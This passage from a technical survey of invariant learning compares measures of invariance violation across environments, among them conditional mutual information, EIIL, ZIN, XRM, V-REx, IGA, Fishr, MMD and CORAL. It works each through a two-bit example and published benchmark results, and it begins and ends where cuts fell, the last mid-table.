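The last row shows Kamath and colleagues' counterexample, which has different error rates and an IRMv1 penalty of zero. Conditional mutual information compares the label's distribution across environments separately at each value of $Z$, so differences at one value can't cancel those at another, but the violation it measures is tiny.

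For two labels and small differences between environments, the measure is close to a weighted version of the gap between calibration curves:

$$I(Y;E\mid Z)\approx\frac{1}{2\ln 2}\;\mathbb{E}_Z\!\left[\frac{\mathrm{Var}_e\big(r_e(Z)\big)}{r(Z)\,(1-r(Z))}\right]$$

Here $r_e(z)$ is the rate of positive labels at $z$ in environment $e$, and $r(z)$ is the pooled rate. The denominator gives differences between environments more weight when the label is nearly certain. Disease rates of 1% at one hospital and 2% at another add about 17 times as much as rates of 50% and 51%.

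The measure also depends on the share of the data that comes from each environment. If only 1% of the examples came from the second environment, the value for colour would fall from 0.014 to 0.0006 bits, even though the correlation would be just as unstable. Comparing two datasets by this number makes sense only after weighting their environments equally.

If $I(Y;E\mid Z)$ is small, the label and the environment are nearly unrelated given $Z$. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) proves a similar guarantee for the class-conditional version of the measure, and similar reasoning works here. For any function of the label and any function of the environment with values between $-1$ and $1$, the average size of their covariance given $Z$ is at most $\sqrt{2\ln 2\cdot I(Y;E\mid Z)}$. For colour this limit is 0.14, and the actual covariance between the label and the environment, both coded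 as $\pm1$, is 0.10 in size.

Adding features to $Z$ can raise or lower the measure. *When Shift Happens* (2025) proves that it falls when the added features are informative about the label, as when smoking history accounts for a difference in cancer rates between hospitals. The proof does not apply to added features that both the label and the environment influence, such as colour. Adding colour to shape raises the measure from 0 to 0.012 bits.

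### Two predictors and a generator

We can't calculate these entropies exactly for text or images, but we can train two predictors, give only one of them the environment label, and compare their losses. *Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) builds a training method on this comparison. The method aims to select the words in a text that justify a label, such as a beer reviewer's score for smell. Reviewers who like a beer's smell often like its taste too, so a system that looks only for predictive words may select the sentence about taste. Using the brand of beer as the environment can reveal this mistake, because some brands smell better than they taste, and knowing the brand can then help predict the smell score from the taste sentence.

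The method trains three networks. A *generator* selects the words $Z$, one predictor sees only $Z$, and the other sees $Z$ and $E$. Let $L_i$ be the loss of the predictor without the environment label and $L_e$ the loss of the predictor with it. Each predictor minimises its own loss, while the generator minimises

$$L_i+\lambda\,h(L_i-L_e)$$

where $h$ is an increasing function such as $h(t)=\max(t,0)$. The generator thus looks for words that predict the label well but leave the second predictor no advantage. The three networks take turns to update. Under an assumed causal graph, Chang and colleagues prove that the true cause of the label gives the lowest loss in the worst possible test environment.

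Their toy example shows how little variation the method needs in principle. The cause $X_1$ and the effect $X_2$ each agree with the label 90% of the time. The environments differ only in how often $X_1$ equals 1, which is 50% of examples in the first and 60% in the second. This changes the label's base rate, which raises the chance of a positive label given $X_2=1$ from 0.9 to 0.926. The violation is zero for the cause and 0.0017 bits for the effect. That is the right result for Chang and colleagues, who want to exclude effects, but someone diagnosing a disease from its symptoms would lose a symptom even though its frequency in people with and without the disease never changed.

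### Why the estimate can err in either direction

The difference between the two losses equals the conditional mutual information only if both predictors are as good as possible, which Chang and colleagues assume. In general,

$$L_i-L_e=I(Y;E\mid Z)+\big[L_i-H(Y\mid Z)\big]-\big[L_e-H(Y\mid Z,E)\big]$$

On new data, both brackets are zero or positive on average. The estimate is too high when the first predictor fits poorly and too low when the second does.

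Suppose the risk of disease rises along a curve with the severity of a symptom. The curve is the same at two hospitals, but one sees mostly mild cases and the other mostly severe ones. A single straight line will fit the combined data badly. A predictor that is also given the hospital's name can fit a separate line for each hospital, so its loss falls even though the relation is invariant.

The opposite error occurs with colour. A logistic regression that takes $X_2$ and $E$ as two separate inputs can raise or lower all its predictions in one environment, but it can't give colour more weight in one environment than in the other. Positive and negative labels are symmetric in the example, so shifting the predictions doesn't help, and the estimated violation is exactly zero. Adding the product of $X_2$ and $E$ as a third input recovers the full 0.014 bits.

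Sampling noise can also push the estimate up or down. The second predictor can ignore $E$, so with ideal fitting its loss on the training data is never higher than the first predictor's. For a two-valued feature with no violation, the estimate from $n$ training examples averages about $1.44/n$ bits. With 100 examples, shape's average score is about 0.014 bits, the same as colour's true value. On new examples, the average for shape is about $-0.014$ bits, because the second predictor has fitted extra noise.

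Training the three networks together adds another source of error. The second predictor has to adapt whenever the generator changes its selection, and if it adapts too slowly, the objective penalizes spurious words too little. With $h(t)=t$, which the method also permits, the generator can lower its objective by selecting words on which the second predictor does badly. Using $\max(t,0)$ removes that reward once the difference is below zero.

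### Kernel tests

Kernel methods compare environments without training two competing predictors. They represent the label's distribution given $Z$ as an operator between function spaces, estimate one operator per environment and measure how much the operators differ. The discrepancy in *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) is the sum of squared distances between each environment's operator and the average operator. It is zero exactly when the label has the same distribution given the chosen features in every environment.

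When $Z$ has only a few values, a standard likelihood-ratio test can test the same thing, and the sample size it needs is easy to calculate. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it needs about 480 examples in total to detect colour's violation with 80% probability, and about 7,400 to detect the zero-gradient predictor's. When $Z$ is continuous, examples rarely share a value, so a kernel test has to treat nearby values as comparable. The number of examples it needs depends on how smoothly the label's distribution changes with $Z$, and can grow quickly with the dimension of $Z$. The usual implementations also compare every pair of examples, so 10,000 examples require a kernel matrix with 100 million entries.

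### Searching for the worst split

All these measures require someone to have recorded the environments. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, turned the measurement round for data without such records. Instead of fixing the environments and looking for a model with low violation, their method, EIIL, fixes a model and looks for the split of the data on which its violation is highest. It has three steps:

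1. Train a *reference model* on the pooled data, usually by ERM, and freeze it.
2. Give each training example $i$ a probability $q_i$ of belonging to the first of two environments, and adjust these probabilities by gradient ascent to maximise the IRMv1 gradient penalty of the reference model.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the inferred environments, with IRM or GroupDRO.

Because the reference model is fixed, its contribution to the gradient from each example is just a number. For the colour predictor $f=0.7X_2$ with square loss, that number is

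$$f(f-Y)=0.49-0.7\,X_2Y$$

which is $-0.21$ when colour agrees with the label and $+1.19$ when it disagrees. To make the two environments' gradients as large as possible, the search puts all the negative numbers in one environment and all the positive ones in the other. In the first inferred environment colour is always right, and in the second it is always wrong. The penalty is 26 times as large as with the original environments (weighting each by its share of the data, as EIIL does), and the conditional mutual information for colour rises from 0.014 to 0.610 bits, which is all the uncertainty there was. Shape still has an error rate of 25% in both, so invariant training now has an easy choice.

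ERM on both bits leads to the same split. Its predictions take the sign of $X_2$, and an example's contribution is negative when the predicted sign is right and positive when it is wrong. In this case, EIIL therefore separates the reference model's correct predictions from its mistakes.

The table gives the main results in percent. Adult-Confounded is a fairness test that Creager and colleagues built from 1994 American census records. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and the correlation between income and combinations of race and sex reverses between training and test. Waterbirds contains pictures of land and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, with only 56 training pictures of waterbirds on land.

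| Dataset and score | ERM | EIIL | Training with recorded environments or groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, test accuracy | 13.8 | 68.4 | 65.5 (IRM) |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 60.3 | 78.7 | 84.6 (GroupDRO) |
| Adult-Confounded, test accuracy | 31.1 | 78.8 | not reported |
| CivilComments, worst group | 61.6 | 67.0 | 69.8 (GroupDRO) |

On Colored MNIST, EIIL did slightly better without environment labels than IRM did with them, although the difference is about the size of the variation between runs. The worked example suggests why, since error rates of 0.1 and 0.2 give a much weaker contrast than 0 and 1. On Adult-Confounded, EIIL also beat a method that reweights difficult examples (61.3%), and its probabilities were better calibrated at test time.

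These figures are optimistic for a method meant to work without group labels. For CivilComments, Creager and colleagues tuned every method by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires knowing the groups. On Waterbirds, the search worked better with a reference model that was not fully trained, probably because networks learn the background before the bird.

### The bias of the reference model

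EIIL works only if the reference model relies on the spurious feature. If the reference is the shape predictor $0.5X_1$, the same calculation splits the examples into one environment where shape agrees with the label and one where it doesn't. Shape then looks maximally unstable, while colour has an error rate of 15% in both environments, so invariant training keeps colour.

Creager and colleagues tested this by varying the label noise in Colored MNIST, which sets the error rate of a predictor that uses only shape. Above 20% noise, EIIL matched or beat IRM. Between 10% and 20% it was worse than IRM but better than ERM, and below 10% it failed while ERM did well. This fits the two-bit calculation, in which ERM switches from colour to shape once shape's error rate falls below colour's average of 15%. When they replaced the ERM reference with a hand-made colour predictor, EIIL did well at every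 noise level. So the environments inferred from an ERM reference are good only when the strongest feature in the pooled data is one the user wants to remove.

### What pooled data cannot show

Choosing a better search procedure would not remove this dependence. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show that inputs and labels alone don't determine which features are invariant. Their example is the two-bit problem with its environment labels removed. In the pooled data, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour 85%, independently given the label. Two different processes produce these data:

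- Shape agrees 75% of the time in both environments, while colour agrees 90% of the time in one and 80% in the other.
- Colour agrees 85% of the time in both environments, while shape agrees 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other.

The pooled probabilities are identical, so any algorithm given only pooled data must treat the two cases alike and will be wrong in at least one. Lin and colleagues prove that the same ambiguity arises for essentially any distribution of inputs and labels made by mixing environments.

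They also made an image version of the second process, in which colour is stable and digit shape reverses at test. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Method | Shape stable | Colour stable |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM with true environments | 66.4 | 84.7 |

EIIL fails in the second column because it treats the strongest feature as spurious in both cases. ERM makes the opposite assumption and fails in the first. Only IRM does well in both, because it has the environment labels.

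### Splitting by time or place

Lin and colleagues' method, also called ZIN, uses an additional variable $T$ recorded with each example, such as its date or location. A small network $\rho$ assigns examples to environments using $T$ alone. The penalty is again a difference between two fitted losses, here the loss of one shared classifier minus the loss of classifiers fitted separately to each inferred environment. Training chooses $\rho$ to maximise this penalty, and chooses the representation to minimise it together with the ordinary loss.

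With log loss and ideal classifiers, the method identifies the invariant features $V$ under two main conditions:

$$H(Y\mid V,\rho(T))=H(Y\mid V)\quad\text{for every split }\rho$$

$$H(Y\mid S_k)-H(Y\mid S_k,\rho(T))\ge C>0\quad\text{for some split }\rho$$

The first condition is that no split based on $T$ makes the invariant features look unstable. The second is that for every spurious feature $S_k$, some split exposes it. Lin and colleagues prove that the two conditions are necessary and sufficient when the model selects from a list of features and each feature adds information about the label. They do not prove this for deep networks that have to extract the features.

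The first condition rules out splits that can depend on the label. If all positive examples go to one environment and all negative ones to the other, the environment reveals the label, and even the best features appear to violate invariance. EIIL allows this kind of split because it fits a separate, unconstrained probability of environment membership for each example. Its success on Colored MNIST comes from the choice of reference model, for which the theory offers no guarantee.

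Real variables satisfy the conditions to different degrees. In one test, models trained on satellite data from elsewhere had to classify land cover in Africa. ZIN reached 66.1% accuracy when $T$ was location and 62.5% when it was climate, compared with 64.8% for EIIL and 58.3% for ERM. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy with climate to the first condition, which climate satisfies less well because it helps to predict vegetation directly. For house prices, they used the year of construction as $T$, training on houses built up to 1950 and testing on newer ones. The mean squared error was 0.33 for ZIN, 0.48 for ERM and 0.96 for EIIL.

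The second condition matters in their experiment on detecting smiles in photographs of faces, where gender was the spurious feature. ZIN had no gender labels, only annotations such as "young" and "eyeglasses". With one annotation, its worst test accuracy was 47.6%, the same as for ERM. With seven, it was 67.3%, compared with 75.0% for IRM using gender as the environment. One of the seven was "high cheekbones", which smiling itself probably affects, so the first condition may not hold even though accuracy improved.

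*Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) extends the negative result to recommender systems that infer a hidden environment from users' choices. It proves that without restrictions on the model, no amount of data determines either the hidden environment or which parts of the representation are independent of it. Any invertible recoding of the environment fits the data equally well, and mixing the stable and unstable parts of the representation doesn't change the fit if the final layer undoes the mixing. The proposed remedy, like ZIN's, ties the environment to recorded information, in this case about users.

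Having environment labels doesn't always help either. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) show for a linear model that even unlimited data may not identify the invariant features if the spurious ones don't vary between the labelled environments. This corresponds to a failure of ZIN's second condition. They also construct problems where the data do identify the invariant features but no efficient algorithm can find them, assuming an unproved hardness conjecture.

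### Newer methods for finding environments

Inputs and labels alone are not enough to find environments, so every method that uses only these must assume something about what spurious features look like. Most assume that networks learn spurious features early and easily, and they differ in how they use this assumption to split the data into environments.

Splitting data into environments by which examples a reference model gets wrong stops working once the model memorises those examples. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) reports that on Waterbirds, an earlier method of this kind led to 79% worst-group accuracy when the reference model's training was stopped at exactly the right moment, and 68% without early stopping. Finding that moment required validation data with group labels, which are assumed to be unavailable in this setting.

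XRM trains two networks on separate random halves of the data. When the network that was not trained on an example misclassifies it, XRM may replace the example's label with that wrong answer. The probability of replacement rises with the network's confidence, from 0 for a pure guess to 1 for complete certainty, so with two classes and 90% confidence it is 0.8. Each network learns the other's mistakes and relies more and more on the shortcut. After training, the examples that either network misclassifies form one environment and the rest form the other. XRM chooses its settings by the number of replaced labels, so it needs no recorded groups.

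With GroupDRO as the second stage, XRM's environments gave an average worst-group accuracy of 78.1% over seven datasets, compared with 70.1% for human annotations. All of this advantage comes from a version of Colored MNIST on which XRM's environments gave 69.7% and human annotations gave 10.1%. Over the other six datasets, XRM averaged 79.5% and human annotations averaged 80.1%. Matching the annotations is still a good result, but XRM will probably fail where the easy feature is the stable one, as EIIL did.

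Huang, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*, improve the split into environments while the invariant model trains. Their network has a separate output layer for each environment, and each example is assigned to the environment whose layer predicts it best. One penalty keeps the split from simply separating examples by label. Another keeps the current invariant model's loss similar across environments, so that the split doesn't make features that already seem stable look unstable. The two penalties serve the same purpose as ZIN's first condition.

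*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also derives the split from the model being trained. It computes how much closer each example's features are to the average of its own class than to the average of the other, and divides the data at the median of this difference. Even under ideal conditions, the two halves differ less than those of EIIL's split. If the background contradicts the label in 5% of the pictures, an ideal split puts all of these pictures in one half, where they make up 10%.

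In their comparisons on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 78.9% with the split from the model itself, 69.0% with a split from a separate frozen model, and 73.0% without any invariance penalty. A badly matched split may be worse than none, though these are averages of only three runs. When they then refitted the final classifier on validation data with group labels, giving each group equal weight, all four versions they compared scored between 90% and 92%. Someone with even a modest amount of group-labelled data may gain more by using it this way than by inferring environments.

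Other recent methods build more human knowledge into the search. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift*, cluster industrial data by features that describe operating conditions, and merge clusters too small for a stable estimate of the penalty. *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (2025) assigns each whole recorded trajectory of a physical system to an environment when the number of environments is unknown. It chooses the assignment with the lowest prediction error, whereas EIIL chooses the one with the highest violation.

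*Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (Matymov, Tran and Filippone, 2025) creates environments by transforming the data, for example by changing how strongly colour follows the label, and learns a distribution over how often to use each transformation. The model and this distribution are trained to minimise the same objective, which includes the invariance penalty. The distribution could therefore drift towards transformations under which the model has no violation, and only a term that keeps it close to a fixed starting distribution prevents this. The user also has to supply the transformations, so a user who knows to vary colour must already suspect that it is spurious.

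## Measuring violation by differences in risks, gradients and feature distributions

With recorded or inferred environments, the check that needs the least computation is to measure how much one summary statistic varies across them. The statistic may be the average loss, the gradient of the loss, or the mean or covariance of the features. These comparisons need no bins, and most need no extra networks, so researchers often use them as penalties. But most of them test something other than predictive invariance, and some can give the invariant predictor a higher violation than the spurious one.

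### Differences in risk

If a predictor relies on a feature whose relation to the label changes, its risk usually changes too. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, therefore measure violation by the variance of the risks across the $m$ training environments, which they call V-REx:

$$\text{V-REx}(f)=\frac1m\sum_e\big(R^e(f)-\bar R(f)\big)^2$$

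Here $\bar R$ is the average of the risks. The measure is zero exactly when every environment has the same risk. In the two-bit example, $0.7X_2$ has risks of 0.185 and 0.325, so its V-REx is $0.07^2=0.0049$. For $0.5X_1$, both risks are 0.375, so the measure is zero.

V-REx also detects the zero-gradient predictor that IRMv1 misses, but only weakly. The predictor's risks are 0.151 and 0.167, with a variance of 0.00007. The penalty weight would have to exceed about 610 for the invariant predictor $0.8X_1$ to have a lower objective.

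A predictor can have equal risks across environments and still use colour. For $f=w_1X_1+w_2X_2$, the only part of the risk that varies between environments is $b_e\,w_2(aw_1-1)$, where $a=\mathbb{E}[X_1Y]$ and $b_e=\mathbb{E}[X_2Y]$. If $w_1=1/a$, this term is zero whatever the weight $w_2$ on colour. Unlike the extra solutions of IRMv1, these are harmless in training because they always have a higher risk than the invariant predictor (at least 0.28 in Kamath and colleagues' counterexample, against 0.18).

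The opposite error matters more: V-REx penalises a truly invariant predictor when some environments are noisier than others. In a version of Arjovsky and colleagues' regression example, a cause $X_1$ has variance 1, the label is $Y=X_1+N$, and an effect of the label is $X_2=Y+M$, where the noise $M$ has variance 1. The variance of $N$ is 1 in the first environment and 2 in the second. As in the original, $f=X_1$ is invariant in IRM's sense. Its risk is half the variance of $N$, which is 0.5 in the first environment and 1 in the second, so its V-REx is 0.0625. The error of $f=X_2$ is $M$, so its risk is 0.5 in both environments and its V-REx is zero. Yet if $M$ had variance 4 in a new environment, the risk of $f=X_2$ would rise to 2.

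Krueger and colleagues derive this failure themselves and observe it in simulations. In one setting with varying label noise, the mean squared error of the estimated weights on the effects was 19.2 for their method and 0.10 for IRM. Subtracting the variance of $Y$ from each environment's risk did not fix this. Equalizing the risks does select the cause if only the noise in the effects varies. They also prove that in a linear model, equal risks under three different interventions on each input are enough to identify the direct causes.

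A spurious feature can reduce the measured violation. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (Wang, He and Cui, 2026) expands V-REx in powers of the weight on a single feature. The first-order term is negative if the feature predicts the label better in environments where the risk is high. Giving such a feature a small weight lowers the risk most where it was highest, which brings the risks closer together.

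With a two-valued label, a change in the noise at a given $z$ also changes the average label, so it is a real violation. An invariant predictor can still have different risks if one environment has more hard cases. Kamath and colleagues construct a feature with values $-1$, 0 and 1 for which the average label is always 0.3 times the feature. A feature value of 0 doesn't help predict the label. The best predictor's risk is 0.47 when a third of the examples have the value 0 and 0.485 when two thirds do, although the label's distribution given the feature is the same in both environments.

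The pneumonia data have a much larger difference of this kind. A model that predicts the hospital's base rate for every patient has a squared error of 0.225 at Mount Sinai and 0.012 at the NIH, because almost nobody in the NIH data has pneumonia. To equalise the errors, a model would have to become nearly perfect at Mount Sinai or get worse at the NIH.

Krueger and colleagues intend part of this sensitivity. If the risk is high in one environment because the model fits that environment badly, a penalty on the difference in risks pushes the model to fit it better. But the measure doesn't distinguish a bad fit from unavoidable noise. Like IRMv1, it also needs held-out data. Both penalties fell close to zero when Krueger and colleagues trained a network on Colored MNIST by ERM long enough to memorise the examples.

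### Differences in gradients

A gradient shows how a model would change if training continued on one environment alone. Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, use this to approximate predictive invariance. They model the label's distribution in each environment as the shared model after one small gradient step on that environment's data. If the steps are the same, so are the resulting models. Their method, inter-environment gradient alignment (IGA), penalises the variance of the gradients:

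$$\text{IGA}(f)=\frac1m\sum_e\Big\lVert\nabla_\theta R^e-\overline{\nabla_\theta R}\Big\rVert^2$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and the bar for the average over environments. IGA is zero when all environments have the same average gradient. IRMv1 requires each environment's gradient to be zero, but only with respect to a single multiplier of the output.

With respect to that multiplier alone, $0.7X_2$ has gradients of $-0.07$ and $+0.07$, so its IGA is 0.0049. This equals its V-REx because $\mathbb{E}[f^2]$ is the same in both environments, so both measures reduce to the difference in $\mathbb{E}[fY]$. The overconfident shape predictor $0.9X_1$ has a gradient of 0.36 in both environments. IRMv1 penalises it, but its IGA is zero, which is right if the goal is invariance and the predictor can be recalibrated later.

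The result changes if the gradient covers all the weights, as it does in the original method. The shape predictor is then $0.5X_1+0\cdot X_2$, and the derivative of its risk with respect to the unused colour weight is $-0.6$ in the first environment and $-0.45$ in the second, because adding colour would reduce the risk more in the first. The IGA of this invariant predictor is therefore 0.0056, compared with 0.0112 for $0.7X_2$. IGA also depends on how the model is built, as well as on its predictions. If a network multiplies colour by two weights in succession, setting both to zero removes the penalty, because the derivative with respect to each weight contains the other as a factor.

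Averaging the gradients also discards how much they differ between examples. Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2021), in *Fishr*, compare that spread. For each weight, they compute the variance of the single-example gradients within an environment. The vector of these variances is $v_e$, with average $\bar v$ over environments, and the measure is

$$\text{Fishr}(f)=\frac1m\sum_e\lVert v_e-\bar v\rVert^2$$

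The gradient with respect to the multiplier of $0.7X_2$ is $-0.21$ for an example whose colour agrees with the label and $1.19$ for one whose colour doesn't. Its variance is $1.96\,\beta(1-\beta)$, which is 0.176 in the first environment and 0.314 in the second, so the Fishr penalty is 0.0047. For $0.5X_1$, the variance is 0.1875 in both environments.

Fishr is closely related to V-REx. Ramé and colleagues point out that, for a classifier trained with log loss, the gradient with respect to the constant term is the predicted probability minus the label. The average square of this gradient in an environment is the mean squared error there, so equalising it across environments equalises the squared errors. For each of the other weights, the average squared gradient is the squared error with each example weighted by the square of the corresponding feature. If the features are 0 or 1, matching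 these averages compares risks among examples that share a feature, a finer test than comparing overall risks. Training with Fishr on Colored MNIST reduced the squared difference between the risks in the two training environments from 0.01 to 0.000004.

The argument uses the average squared gradient, whereas the formula subtracts the mean gradient before squaring. Ramé and colleagues found little difference in practice, since the mean gradients are close to zero at the end of training. When they are not, the formula can miss a violation. For example, Fishr is zero for $0.7X_2$ if colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one environment and 10% of the time in the other, because $\beta(1-\beta)$ is the same for 0.1 and 0.9. ERM would ignore colour if the two environments had equal amounts of data, but it would use colour if the first were much larger.

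The table applies the measures to the regression example with varying label noise, using gradients for the multiplier only.

| Measure | $f=X_1$ (cause) | $f=X_2$ (effect) |
|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 0.0625 | 0 |
| IGA | 0 | 0 |
| Fishr | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| IRMv1, summed | 0 | 2 |

Only IRMv1 ranks the two correctly. $X_2$ violates invariance because the average label is $\tfrac23X_2$ in the first environment and $\tfrac34X_2$ in the second. IGA doesn't detect this because it compares only the multiplier's gradient, which happens to be 1 in both environments.

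On Colored MNIST, where the noise is the same in every environment, Ramé and colleagues got test accuracies of 71.2% with Fishr, 67.2% with V-REx and 65.6% with IRM. They used the training settings selected for IRM, which gave Fishr no advantage, but the search that selected those settings used test labels.

### Differences in feature distributions

Computing risks or gradients requires labels. Measures that compare the distribution of $Z$ alone work even when one environment has no labels, but they test only marginal invariance.

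*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares two distributions through a kernel $k$, a function that scores the similarity of two points. If $Z,Z'$ are independent draws from one environment and $U,U'$ from another,

$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(Z,Z')]+\mathbb{E}[k(U,U')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(Z,U)]$$

The squared maximum mean discrepancy between two environments is large when feature vectors are more similar within each environment than across the two. With the kernel $k(z,u)=z^\top u$, it equals the squared distance between the environments' feature means, so it can be zero even when the distributions differ. With a Gaussian kernel, it is zero only if the distributions are the same.

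CORAL, short for correlation alignment, compares covariance matrices. For $d$ features with covariance matrices $C_e$ and $C_{e'}$, Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, define it as

$$\text{CORAL}=\frac{1}{4d^2}\lVert C_e-C_{e'}\rVert_F^2$$

where the norm adds up the squares of all the entries. A constant shift leaves the covariance unchanged, so CORAL is zero even if one hospital's scanner adds the same amount to a feature in every image. Some implementations add the distance between the means to catch this.

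Rescaling the features changes both measures, just as it changes the normal-equation residual. Halving every feature divides the squared distance between means by 4 and CORAL by 16. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) notes the extreme case, in which a network could make CORAL zero by mapping all the data to a single point. Values from two networks are comparable only after the features are standardised.

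Small batches cause the opposite error by making CORAL too large. *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy* (2026), like most uses of CORAL, computes the covariances on random batches of training examples. With independent normal features of variance 1 and 32 examples per environment, CORAL averages about 0.016 even when the distributions are identical.

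Colour passes all of these tests. Because $X_2$ is marginally invariant, its true CORAL is zero, and so is its true MMD with any kernel. The pair $(X_1,X_2)$ does have a small violation, because the covariance between shape and colour is 0.4 in the first environment and 0.3 in the second, which gives a CORAL of 0.00125. Dropping either bit removes this violation, and a model trained with this penalty would drop shape because colour is the better predictor in training.

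Results on images are mostly consistent with this. On a version of Colored MNIST in which each environment in turn serves as the test environment, Ramé and colleagues report accuracies of 57.8% for ERM and 58.6% for CORAL, compared with 67.0% for V-REx and 68.8% for Fishr. An MMD penalty reached 63.3%, so matching marginal distributions sometimes reduces the reliance on colour, even though the penalty does not favour dropping colour over shape.

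The class-conditional versions apply the same formulas separately to the examples with each label. Among positive examples, the mean of $X_2$ is 0.8 in the first environment and 0.6 in the second, so the squared distance between means is 0.04. The variances are 0.36 and 0.64, so the CORAL value is 0.020. Both measures are zero for $X_1$. Like Fishr, the covariance version cannot distinguish error rates of 0.1 and 0.9, because they give the same variance.

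These versions need labels in every environment and enough examples of each class. Pneumonia appears in 1.2% of the NIH's X-rays, so a batch of 100 contains about one case, which is too few to estimate a covariance.

Using more environments makes the condition harder to meet. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) measure class-conditional violation by $I(Z;E\mid Y)$, the information the representation carries about the environment once the label is known. They sum it over all pairs of environments, and the sum is zero exactly when every pair has the same distribution of $Z$ within each class. Each extra environment adds nonnegative terms. They prove that if the best representations meet the condition exactly, the information those representations carry about the label can only stay the same or fall as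 environments are added. For example, the representation would have to discard a sign of disease that shows up clearly on most scanners but not on one. The sum also has 3 terms for three environments and 15 for six, so totals are comparable only after dividing by the number of pairs.

### Adversaries and probes

Another way to compare feature distributions is to train a classifier to predict the environment from $Z$. The classifier is called a *probe* if the representation is fixed, and a *domain adversary* if the representation is trained at the same time to make the classifier fail. Marginal invariance holds exactly when no classifier, however powerful, can do better than predictions based only on how common each environment is.

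A real probe can only show that information is present. Suppose it gives environment $e$ the probability $r(e\mid z)$. Then

$$H(E)-\mathbb{E}\big[-\log r(E\mid Z)\big]\;\le\;I(Z;E)$$

The left side is how much the probe reduces uncertainty about the environment. It equals the true information $I(Z;E)$ only if the probe's probabilities are exactly right. A probe that is too simple or not fully trained therefore understates how much information $Z$ encodes about the environment.

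A linear probe can entirely miss a representation's dependence on the environment. Code two equally common environments as $E=\pm1$, let $B$ be a random bit equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, and let $Z=(B,\,BE)$. Each component alone is independent of the environment, and no linear probe on both does better than chance on average log loss, but their product is exactly $E$. A mean-matching measure is also zero, while CORAL is 0.5, because the two components are always equal in one environment and always opposite in the other.

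The problem is worse in adversarial training, because the representation adapts to one adversary's weaknesses. Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, tested this on US census data with gender in place of the environment. Always guessing the more common gender is right 67.5% of the time, but an adversary could still identify gender with 88.8% accuracy from representations trained to defeat an adversary.

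Their alternative minimises an upper bound on $I(Z;E)$, so a bad approximation overstates the violation instead of hiding it. Minimising the bound limits how much information $Z$ carries about the input, and trains a decoder to reconstruct the input from $Z$ and $E$. Since the decoder already has $E$, also storing it in $Z$ doesn't improve the reconstruction. Gender was identifiable with 77.6% accuracy. Accuracy on the original task was 84.2%, against 83.1% for the adversarial method. The bound contains the entropy of the input given $E$, a constant that doesn't affect training but is usually unknown. Without it, the bound gives no absolute value for the violation.

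Even the best possible probe can identify the environment from colour alone only 50% of the time. If the probe is also given the label, it tests class-conditional invariance. Its best strategy is then to guess the first environment when colour agrees with the label and the second when it doesn't, which is right 55% of the time. With 100 test examples, the standard error is 5 points, so this result couldn't be distinguished from chance.

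A successful probe is weak evidence against a predictor because the final classifier may not use the information that the probe found. If one hospital has older patients and age affects the disease in the same way everywhere, a representation that includes age will contain information about the hospital and still satisfy predictive invariance.

### Comparison of the measures

In some simple models the choice of measure hardly matters. Wald and colleagues, in their paper on overfitting, consider linear classifiers on normally distributed features, with equal base rates and one spurious direction whose strength varies between environments. In this setting, matching the score's distribution within each class, calibrating the classifier in each environment and equalizing risks are all equivalent to giving the spurious direction zero weight. The measures give different results when noise, base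 rates or the mix of cases also vary.

The table gives exact values for the two-bit example. The values are for $0.5X_1$ and $0.7X_2$ if a measure needs a predictor, and for the bits $X_1$ and $X_2$ if it needs only features. "Labelled" means labelled examples from every environment. The rows have different units, so values are comparable only within a row.

| Measure | Condition tested | Zero when | Data needed | $X_1$ | $X_2$ |
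|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant causal prediction | predictive, for linear models | test finds same coefficients and errors | labelled | passes | fails |
| IRMv1 penalty, summed | predictive, on average only | rescaling the output helps nowhere | labelled | 0 | 0.0098 |
| Difference in $\mathbb{E}[fY]$ | class-conditional, weak form | $\mathbb{E}[fY]$ is equal | labelled | 0 | 0.14 |
| Calibration curve gap $G$ | predictive | label rates agree in every bin | labelled, many per bin | 0 | 0.010 |
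| ECE, averaged | predictive, plus calibration | confidence equals accuracy in every bin | labelled, many per bin | 0 | 0.05 |
| CLOvE | predictive, plus calibration | confidence equals accuracy at every level | labelled | 0 | 0.005 |
| Variance of ECE | equal calibration error | ECE is equal | labelled, many per bin | 0 | 0 |
| $I(Y;E\mid Z)$, in bits | predictive | environment adds nothing to $Z$ | labelled, two good predictors | 0 | 0.014 |
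| Kernel distance between operators | predictive | label distribution given $Z$ is equal | labelled | 0 | above 0 |
| V-REx | equal risks | risks are equal | labelled | 0 | 0.0049 |
| IGA, multiplier only | predictive, approximately | mean gradients are equal | labelled | 0 | 0.0049 |
| IGA, all weights | predictive, approximately | mean gradients are equal | labelled | 0.0056 | 0.0112 |
| Fishr, multiplier only | equal spread of gradients | gradient variances are equal | labelled | 0 | 0.0047 |
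| MMD, Gaussian kernel | marginal | distributions of $Z$ are equal | no labels | 0 | 0 |
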